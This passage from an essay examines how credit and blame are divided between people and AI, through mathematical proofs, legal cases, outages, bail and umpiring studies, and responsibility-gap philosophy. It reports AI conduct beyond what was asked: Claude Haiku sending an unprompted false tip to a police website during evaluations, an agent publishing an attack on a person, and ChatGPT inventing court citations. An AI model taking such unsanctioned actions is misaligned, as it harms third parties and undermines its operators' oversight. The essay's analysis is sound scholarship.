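The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, made the strongest case for crediting the human. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge's guidance was essential. He also points to Lean's library, mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics written by hundreds, if not thousands, of people. Credit that a user loses could therefore go to these contributors rather than to the AI.

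Marcus's claim is about what would have happened without Alpöge, and an earlier result offers a rough comparison. In August 2026, Claude was asked to prove the hypothesis and failed, but found a lesser result on the way. Scientific American reported that the people overseeing it did little more than tell it to keep going and to "believe in itself". Anthropic presented the result as Claude's own finding. According to the company, Alpöge was one of two staff mathematicians who examined the work afterwards, and another employee, Eric Easley, helped produce the Lean version.

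The same mathematician at the same company was therefore a checker in August and a discoverer in November, and the difference was how much he contributed. This suggests that people can assign credit according to the actual division of work when someone describes it in detail. The comparison supports Marcus less firmly, because the AI may also have improved in those three months. Neither account is disinterested, since Anthropic sells Claude and Alpöge works for Anthropic, so both gain when Claude looks brilliant.

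Journalists were less consistent. On the day of the announcement, Futurism published Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Eight days later, it published a piece by Landymore whose headline calls the result "the AI Proof". The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) also credits AI with the result and adds that humans cannot read it.

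But Landymore blames Alpöge for that unreadability. He calls the decision to release no paper in ordinary mathematical language "eyebrow-raising", and reports that Alpöge first said the proof was over 250,000 pages long and then admitted that this was a joke. The true length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge did decide how to publish, and he would have been just as answerable for an unreadable proof of his own, so the article is not clear evidence of the asymmetry, even though it attributes the proof to the AI and its defects to the human.

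Formal recognition is still to come. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the problem. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) names Alpöge as the person who announced that a proof had been found, but does not mention Claude or state who found it. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only if at least two years have passed since it appeared in a recognised outlet and mathematicians generally accept it. Alpöge posted the proof on his website, so the two years have probably not started.

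The institute links acceptance of the proof to human understanding, and other people may end up doing the work of explaining it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but thirteen of the steps are still unproved assumptions. If someone else makes the proof understandable, mathematicians will have to decide whether that person shares the credit.

### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

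Two months earlier, another proof had caused an open dispute, but almost nobody argued about the AI's share of the credit. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents working at once took 88 hours to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

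By then, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on related problems for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. Buckmaster says they reached key results on two simpler sets of fluid equations on 15 August, and that Lean verified the first AI-generated proof a week later. They then began turning the AI's arguments into readable papers. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and succeeded on 5 September.

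Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians were already trading rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof before the announcement. OpenAI denies any connection with other research, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Buckmaster alleges that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster and Bubeck give different accounts of their conversations. Within days, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, had signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could harm mathematics.

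Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about which people made progress first and whether one group's progress helped the other. An experiment that asks people to divide credit between a user and an AI would miss this dispute. When agents can finish a proof in four days, knowing which problem is within reach becomes very valuable, and OpenAI says it started because of a rumour. Meanwhile, Buckmaster and Alpöge were spending time making their proofs readable, which may earn them respect but doesn't help establish who was first.

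### Rules for authors

Scientific journals decided early on that an AI cannot be an author. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a language model cannot be. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a similar rule later that year. These rules determine who is accountable for a paper, and they also affect credit. If a model wrote most of the text, the people listed as authors still receive all the formal authorship, even if readers think they deserve less.

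STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video of one author explaining the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

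The video makes it harder for people to put their names to proofs they cannot follow. But it cannot show who had the ideas, because a clear explanation of why Claude's chain has √X links shows only that the speaker understands the step. An author could also rehearse an explanation that an AI had written. The committee seems to accept this and to care more about having a person who can answer for the result. Alessio Artuffo, who runs the learning platform Docebo, similarly argues in The Next Web that what matters in office work is whether the person behind it can defend it and fix it.

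### Who took the blame

Courts have applied that principle to lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief, which cited court decisions that did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

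Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases, which should reduce his blame under the Path Model. Castel found bad faith largely because the lawyers kept defending the cases after their opponents and the court had questioned them. Courts in several countries have since penalised other lawyers for invented citations, and ignorance becomes a weaker excuse with each new case.

The court jointly fined LoDuca, who had relied on a colleague, and Schwartz, who had relied on an AI. Trusting an AI was evidently no better an excuse than trusting a person, which fits the blame half of claim (b), although a joint fine does not show whether the judge thought the two lawyers equally at fault. OpenAI was not fined, but this is no evidence that Castel considered it blameless, because it was not a party to the case and the rules he applied are for disciplining lawyers and litigants.

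Amazon also attributed an outage to user error rather than to its AI coding tool, Kiro. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that one of the company's cloud services had been down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Kiro make changes. Amazon replied that someone had set the access permissions wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. The Next Web states that Amazon also laid off staff over an AI agent's mistakes, but it describes neither the mistakes nor what the staff had done, so the claim needs better evidence.

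In the third case, no user had asked for the harmful act. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. The police had marked the tip as spam. They called the company's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

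| Case | What people did | What the AI did | Who blamed whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Filed a brief without checking it | Invented court decisions | The judge blamed the lawyers and their firm | $5,000 fine |
| Amazon outage | Gave the tool too much access | Made changes that interrupted a service | Amazon blamed user error | Tighter controls on access |
| Philadelphia tip | Ran the AI with access to live websites | Sent a false tip unprompted | The police blamed Anthropic for the delay | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

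Blame seems to stay with a user who approved the output and move to the company when no user did, though the Amazon case fits this pattern less well. The lawyers were blamed for output they had approved, as Robin was in the blog post experiment. Amazon's engineers let the tool act and may never have approved the particular change that caused the outage. In that respect they resemble Henry, whose AI robbed a bank after he asked it for money. Participants blamed the AI more than Henry, whereas Amazon blamed the user.

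The second half of the pattern depends on the Philadelphia case, where Anthropic built, deployed and ran the AI. The police therefore had no separate user to blame, and they reportedly complained about slow detection, which is a human failing. A company can also take blame when a user is careless, as Tesla did in the Benavides verdict.

Blame may depend as much on who assigns it as on who approved the output. Amazon was judging an accident that involved its own product, while the judge and the police were outsiders. Employees also have their own interests. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports a study by the consultancy BCG in which, in contrast to Amazon's statement, human workers were more likely to blame mistakes on AI "employees". This resembles the bias Dong and Bocian found in car owners, who judged themselves more leniently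 than they judged others. The label "employee" may also make it more believable that the AI was at fault.

A clearer test would be a case where a customer's agent does harm the customer never approved, and outsiders judge the customer and the developer separately. The case of the agent that published an attack on Shambaugh came close, but the agent's operator stayed anonymous, so nobody could hold them accountable by name.

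## How expected credit and blame change the way people use and check AI

Deepak told his managers which coding agents he used, and they praised the agents. A colleague who saw this would have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, or to stop using it for work that a manager will judge. The colleague might be wrong about how managers would react, but people act on the credit and blame they expect.

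### An illustrative model

Whether the credit discount puts people off using AI depends on how large it is compared with what the AI adds. In an example with invented numbers, a worker gains 100 in credit if a task succeeds and loses 100 in blame if it fails. The chance of success is 80% when working alone and 90% with AI. The expected value is the chance of success times the credit, minus the chance of failure times the blame, so working alone is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

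| How the person works | Chance of success | Credit | Blame | Expected value | Value of one more percentage point of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80% | 100 | 100 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Openly with AI, less credit | 90% | 70 | 100 | 53 | 1.7 |
| Openly with AI, less credit and less blame | 90% | 70 | 60 | 57 | 1.3 |
| With AI, hidden and undetected | 90% | 100 | 100 | 80 | 2.0 |

If credit falls to 70, the worker does better without the AI, even though using it would give the employer ten more successes in every 100 tasks. Open use is worthwhile for the worker only if credit stays above about 78 or the AI raises the chance of success further. With a 98% chance of success, open use would be worth about 67 to the worker even at a credit of 70.

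The last column shows how much the worker gains from checking. Each added percentage point of success turns one failure in 100 tasks into a success, so the worker gains the credit and avoids the blame. Suppose a check adds five points and takes effort worth 8. The check is worth 10 to someone working alone and 8.5 to someone who uses AI openly and gets less credit, so both should do it. If blame also falls to 60, the check is worth only 6.5, and the worker skips it. So if blame stays with the user, as claim (b) predicts, it helps keep users checking.

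A more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to catch. A check that catches half of all errors adds ten points to unaided work but only five to work done with AI. The value of the check falls from 20 to 10 even when the person gets full credit and blame, and the credit discount lowers it further to 8.5. Most of the drop comes from the AI's accuracy, and checking less for that reason may be sensible.

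Credit and blame can also distort what people do with advice. Suppose an AI recommends one treatment and a doctor prefers another.

- **Defensive overriding:** The doctor gives the AI's treatment an 80% chance of working and their own 70%. Following the AI earns 70 in credit, overriding it earns 100, and failure costs 100 either way. Following is worth 36 and overriding 40, so the doctor rejects the better treatment.
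- **Defensive following:** The doctor gives the AI's treatment a 70% chance and their own 75%. Success earns 100 either way, but failure costs 60 after following the AI and 100 after overriding it. Following is worth 52 and overriding 50, so the doctor again chooses the worse treatment.

The model leaves out the time that AI saves, which could make open use worthwhile despite the discount. It also leaves out any desire to do good work for its own sake. The table lists the model's predictions and whether anyone has observed them.

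| Prediction | Cause in the model | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| People hide their AI use | They keep full credit if nobody finds out | Partly, mainly as under-reporting in a survey |
| People avoid useful AI | The credit discount outweighs the better results | Yes, among freelancers who could turn down an AI's advice |
| Defensive overriding | Following the AI earns less credit | Yes, in the same experiment |
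| Defensive following | A mistake that matches the AI's advice brings less blame | Judges' decisions fit, but nobody measured the blame they expected |
| People check less because blame moves to the AI | Each error costs them less | Not yet |

### Turning down useful advice

The best evidence that people reject AI advice to protect their image comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a field experiment by the economist David Almog. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them $10 each to sort 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Workers chose a category for each photograph and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, workers could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

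A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and the scores affected who would get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI help, so the instructions gave them no reason to avoid the AI.

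| Average result | AI reliance private | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the advice | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The drop in final accuracy has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 4 points. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not significantly more accurate. These workers were also no better at spotting bad advice. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches in the private group's data, that group's average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 points. The visible group's gain was 20.3 points, about what it would have been if these workers had rejected the extra recommendations at random.

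Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%, which is 8.6 points more than the visible group and almost 6 points more than the private group. Being watched therefore accounts for only 2.7 points of the visible group's shortfall. Overconfidence may explain some of the rest.

Half of the visible group read a reassuring message that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform, but they relied on the AI no more than the others. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the message had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

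Almog also examined what workers feared their AI use would suggest about them. Each worker chose whether their public feedback would compliment their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of workers who had read that the feedback would also say whether they used more AI than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both groups.

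#### Whether the fear was justified

Workers were right to expect a penalty for relying on AI, at least from other workers. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score 20 profiles that showed accuracy and AI reliance. Part of their pay depended on how accurate a highly scored worker was in the second job. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised the score by 1 point, and each extra point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

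In Almog's mathematical model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their first answer is below the AI's accuracy of 85%. If evaluators penalise reliance, this threshold falls by the ratio of the penalty to the reward for accuracy. With the ratio from the workers' own scores, the threshold would fall from 85% to 49%. A worker who was 60% confident before seeing the advice would then keep their answer, even though switching would usually be better.

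The evaluators' penalty for relying on the AI may have been fair. Suppose two workers both scored 80%, but one switched answers on 10% of the photographs and the other on 50%. The first probably recognised more photographs unaided and might do better next time. To tell whether the penalty was a mistake, we would need to know whether workers who relied less on the AI did better in the second job than others with the same initial score. Even a sensible penalty can lower accuracy, though, because it encourages workers to reject good advice to look skilled.

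### Hiding AI use

Most people who use a chatbot can choose whether to mention it, unlike Almog's workers, who could not hide their switches. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that people who disclose using AI are trusted less, in tasks ranging from communication to analysis and art. They found this penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a rule requiring disclosure may make more people disclose, but it would not prevent the loss of trust.

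Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, attributes the penalty for disclosing AI use to three impressions. The person seems to be working in an unusual way, to be less committed to the job, and to be presenting work that does not reflect their own judgment. If so, the first impression should fade as AI becomes normal, but the other two could last, except perhaps for people who can show what they put into the work.

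Being caught using AI reduces trust more than admitting it, according to the University of Arizona summary of the research. In the illustrative model, suppose credit for a success falls to 40, rather than 70, when someone else discovers the AI use. If *q* is the chance of discovery, hidden use is worth 80 − 54*q*.

| Chance of discovery | Best choice for the worker |
|---|---|
| Below 37% | Use AI and hide it |
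| Above 37% | Work without AI |

With these numbers, hiding AI use is the best choice until the chance of discovery reaches 37%, after which working alone is better. Admitting AI use is never the best choice, though it beats hiding it once the chance of discovery passes 50%. Better detection would therefore reduce concealment by leading people to stop using a useful tool, unless those who admitted using AI also lost less credit for it.

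There is less evidence that people hide their AI use. *Barriers to AI Adoption* cites a university survey by Ling, Kale and Imas, in which people under-reported their use to make a good impression. In Almog's own experiment, about 30% of the workers he asked objected to including their AI use in their public feedback. This is weaker evidence of concealment, because he had reminded them in the instructions that heavy AI use might worry future employers, and some may have just wanted privacy.

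People may also have more reason to hide their use of AI when their income depends on being seen as the creator. *Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that creators are less likely to refuse or qualify a claim of authorship when doing so threatens their income, but it has no data to test this. The hypothesis suggests that the people with the most to lose from the credit discount may be the least likely to appear in studies of people who admit to using AI.

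In the model, people who hide their AI use keep full credit and blame, so they have more reason to check the AI's work than people who disclose their use. But an editor who does not know that an AI wrote the text has no reason to watch for invented sources.

#### Vague instructions

Some people may want to hide what they asked the AI to do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal between accuracy and profit, which let them get a dishonest report without telling the machine to lie.

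Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Henry much less for asking an AI to make money quickly than for ordering it to hack a bank. A user who wants the benefits of a crime could therefore keep the request vague to reduce the blame. The results of the die-roll experiment are consistent with that strategy, but they do not show that people were trying to avoid blame. The participants may have wanted to avoid feeling dishonest, which would matter even if nobody else found out.

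### Advice as cover for a decision

Following a recommendation can protect a person from blame when a decision turns out badly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) looked for this effect among Kentucky judges deciding whether arrested people had to post money to leave jail. An algorithm was already rating each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The ratings did not change, so better predictions cannot explain any effect of the recommendation.

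In Albright's theory, a judge compares the expected penalties for two mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that demanding money bail keeps a defendant in jail half the time, with a penalty to the judge of 20, so the expected penalty is 10. Release without money bail leads to trouble 15% of the time, with a penalty of 100 in public criticism, so the expected penalty is 15 and the judge demands money. If a recommendation to release lowers the penalty from criticism to 60, the expected penalty falls to 9 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's view of the defendant hasn't changed.

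Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation, as the comparison group. Lenient decisions, meaning those that did not require money, rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase came from a different part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk rating, though Albright estimates that they had already considered it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

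The effect also appeared in cases where the rating could hardly have given judges any new information. For people charged with minor offences who had none of the listed risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence that judges wanted protection from blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the state legislature and they thought it expressed what lawmakers intended. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright is more cautious in the abstract of a newer version, which says only that recommendations seem to change the downside of certain decisions.

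Judges who depart from advice may also expect extra blame. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. The mock-juror studies suggest that doctors who contradict an AI also have some reason to expect extra blame.

#### Judges before an election

If judges follow algorithms to protect themselves from blame, they should do so more when the public is watching. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial changed little, so Angelova and colleagues conclude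 that the scrutiny did not make judges use the algorithm more effectively.

According to the appendix by Angelova and colleagues, the data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, but about two-thirds of those defendants got out before trial, so judges had plenty of room to become stricter.

Judges may have become stricter for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. A judge who fears criticism before an election therefore has a reason to detain more people, and would probably start with those who look most dangerous. Comparing defendants just above and just below the algorithm's threshold would help separate the effect of this fear from the effect of the algorithm's advice.

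Following AI advice out of self-interest can also improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges would therefore make fewer mistakes if fear of blame led them to follow it, but the other 10% would make more. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes suggestive evidence that the judges who beat the algorithm are better at picking out what matters from the additional information they have. They would make less use of this skill if they felt pressure to follow the algorithm.

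### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

Tennis provides clearer evidence of how people respond when a machine can publicly correct them, because researchers can measure where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied the introduction of the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system in men's professional tennis from 2006. Officials made the initial call without seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment. If a player challenged the call, a screen in the stadium showed everyone whether the official was right. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could compare 109 matches without review with 589 that had it.

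Officials called more of the closest balls "in". The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. The rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it.

Officials seem to have shifted towards the mistake that was less awkward to correct under the rules. If an official wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally, the correction usually settles who won the point. A mistaken "out" call stops play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too. Officials were apparently not trying to minimise corrections, because the review process corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls.

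Officials also changed their calls after being overruled. For balls within 20 mm of the line, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later balls "in" after a challenge reversed an "out" call than after a challenge upheld one. The equivalent shift towards "out" after a reversed "in" call was 6.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

Tournaments did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events they observed both with and without review, the shift towards "in" calls remained sizable but was no longer statistically significant. The changes within matches make the explanation more convincing, because they don't depend on comparing different tournaments.

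The data leave little room for a general decline in officials' accuracy when Hawk-Eye could catch their mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with an interval from about −2.7 to +0.5. This is the closest evidence on whether people check less when a machine shares the work, but it is not a direct test, because Hawk-Eye exposed the officials' mistakes and took none of the blame for them.

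Baseball umpires show a similar response. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players appeal ball and strike calls to an automated system. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,447 challenges, of which 54% succeeded. After a reversal, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the strike zone where they had made the mistake, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. Players also left many wrong calls unchallenged, so umpires received feedback on only some of their mistakes.

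### When blame improves checking

In the illustrative model, the reward for a check is the number of percentage points it adds to the chance of success, multiplied by the value of each point, which rises with blame. But an overseer who lacks the time to read the output or the power to stop it cannot add any points, so more blame makes the job worse without giving them more reason to check. They may leave, demand higher pay, or spend their effort on looking careful.

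The tennis data are consistent with this. Serves averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h. For balls 20 to 100 mm from the line, which are easier to judge, the error rate fell by about 2 percentage points for both serves and other shots. Within 20 mm of the line, it rose by 7.3 percentage points for serves and fell by 3.1 for other shots, though that fall could be due to chance. These two changes differ by about 10 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 3 to 18 if the estimates are treated as independent.

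Scrutiny may therefore have helped officials when they could see the ball well enough to benefit from extra attention. But serves differ from rally shots in more than speed. Officials know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land, and before Hawk-Eye they made fewer errors on slow serves than on fast rally shots, even though the serves were faster. The increase in errors on the closest serves may also come from the general shift towards "in" calls rather than a lack of time.

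Blame can change behaviour only if people expect it. The manual-mode and drone experiments suggest that overseers without a real choice may feel less responsible than observers think they are, so they may not expect the blame they later get. The blame would then punish them without having made them more careful.

Hong and colleagues suggest that a similar gap could open between users and the people who judge them. They propose that users who feel less in control of an AI's output will feel less accountable for it, especially when the AI seems to act independently, even though their duty to check it before publishing stays the same. Such users might check less even if observers would blame them just as much as before. This could become more common as people delegate more to AI agents, although observers may also blame users less when the AI chose the harmful act.

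How people check AI also depends on which mistakes they are blamed for. An overseer who gets blamed for approving a harmful output, but never for blocking a good one, has a reason to block too much. The judges who detained more defendants before an election may have responded to a similar imbalance. A review by Lerner and Tetlock, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that accountability can reduce or amplify people's biases depending on the conditions. A hospital that counts only the AI errors its doctors miss could therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

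One way to reward checking is to judge overseers partly on how they checked. Mock jurors held a radiologist less liable for reading the scan twice. This offers some support for the approach, because lower liability gives radiologists a reason to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. But a radiologist whose hospital allows time for only one reading cannot get that protection, and may still be blamed for the hospital's staffing decision.

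## What the findings mean for responsibility gaps

People who blame a radiologist for a hospital's staffing decision blame the wrong party. Philosophers who write about AI have mostly worried about a different problem, the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

The best-known argument for responsibility gaps is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes, because users have no reason to expect an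 explosion.

A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the records behind the bad choice did not exist until the vehicle reached Mars. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to deserve blame. Adding a human supervisor often defeats the purpose of using the machine, for example when a program diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist.

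This argument works better for particular errors than for kinds of error. Matthias also says a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make mistakes, so its maker knows in advance that some will happen. Matthias sets this statistical knowledge aside because it cannot rule out any given error. But a manufacturer can be careless without knowing who will get hurt. A manufacturer that knows one lift in a thousand will strand somebody can warn buyers or fit an override, and Matthias concedes in a footnote that one who gives no proper warning might be responsible for selling the lift.

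Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He holds that for a war to be just, "someone must be able to be held responsible for civilian deaths" (quoted in Königs, 2022, *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*). Sparrow thinks an army that kills when no one can be held responsible treats its enemies like vermin.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensation from punishment. Lawmakers can compensate victims through strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund, but punishment is harder to arrange. People who suffer harm look for a culprit, and he expects robots to cause more and more harm. But a robot lacks the moral capacities that would make it deserve punishment, and its makers deserve it only if they meant harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher calls this mismatch between the wish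 to punish and the lack of a fitting target a retribution gap. He predicts the gap but does not use it as an argument against robots.

### Whether careful people leave a gap

Königs accepts that gaps may exist but thinks those who argue for them have not said when they arise. In one of his examples, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly to blame for not trying. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone took due care and meant no harm. This also weakens the fear that gaps would encourage carelessness, because careless people would still face blame, claims for compensation and punishment.

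Robin and the lawyers who filed invented citations were careless, so their cases leave no gap. Other philosophers go further than Königs and deny that gaps arise at all. Daniel Tigard, for example, titled a 2021 paper *There is no techno-responsibility gap*.

In reply to Sparrow, Königs points out that an army can avoid targeting civilians whether or not anyone is answerable for each death. It could also show respect for the dead in other ways, such as a monument or a minute's silence. The second reply is weaker because a bereaved family would still have nobody to question.

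Königs acknowledges a practical difficulty with his account. AI is new and unpredictable, so it is often unclear how much care is enough. Courts and the public will therefore sometimes blame people who took enough care and excuse people who did not. He regards this as a problem of identifying who is responsible, not a true responsibility gap, in which no one is. This distinction may not help a user who is wrongly blamed.

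### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people, not too few. By "responsible" he means answerable, and he holds that people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child. The parents may still demand an explanation, and the driver would wrong them by shrugging the death off as bad luck.

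In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. The same goes for any testers, designers and regulators who contributed.

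Victims cannot realistically demand answers from everyone, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether people could take responsibility for harm simply by declaring that they do. He now suggests that such a declaration gives others permission to hold the volunteer answerable, so that singling that person out is no longer unfair.

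Participants in experiments also don't treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided when the answer format gives them the choice. When they rated the developer, the AI and Henry separately for the bank robbery, the blame added up to far more than 100 points. But they were rating blame, not answerability. Kiener expects that a fair system of answerability would leave little need for blame unless the answers revealed a fault. Most of the stories in the experiments include a human at fault, so we do not know whether a good explanation would satisfy people who want somebody punished.

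### Blame for the nearest human

Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from real accidents. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Elish argues that the operators and pilots took the blame, although the design of the systems had shaped what they could see and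 how well prepared they were to take over.

Accidents like these cannot show how much blame the same people would have received with simpler equipment. Experiments help answer that question, and they support Elish's idea more in some situations than in others. Observers blamed a human more when a manual mode existed, even if there was no time to use it. But they held a nurse much less responsible when she plainly had no control over the hospital's AI. The people most at risk of becoming a crumple zone therefore seem to be those who have an override that is useless in practice.

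The lending experiments provide weaker support because they measured only the employee's share of the blame. People also do not always blame the operator. Mock jurors shifted some of an AI's fault to the victim.

### Whether AI users lose an achievement or only the credit

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, worry about the loss of responsibility for good outcomes. They begin with Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, feeling that there was no point in continuing when he could not compete with machines. They judge how great an achievement is by four things:

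- how valuable the result is
- how far the person caused it, other than by luck
- what it cost the person in effort, time or stress
- how voluntarily the person acted

The effort a task takes has to be weighed together with the training that came before it. An amateur may struggle more than a professional to finish a marathon, but the professional has trained for years. Making a task harder for no reason earns no credit, and finding an easier way to do it can itself be an achievement.

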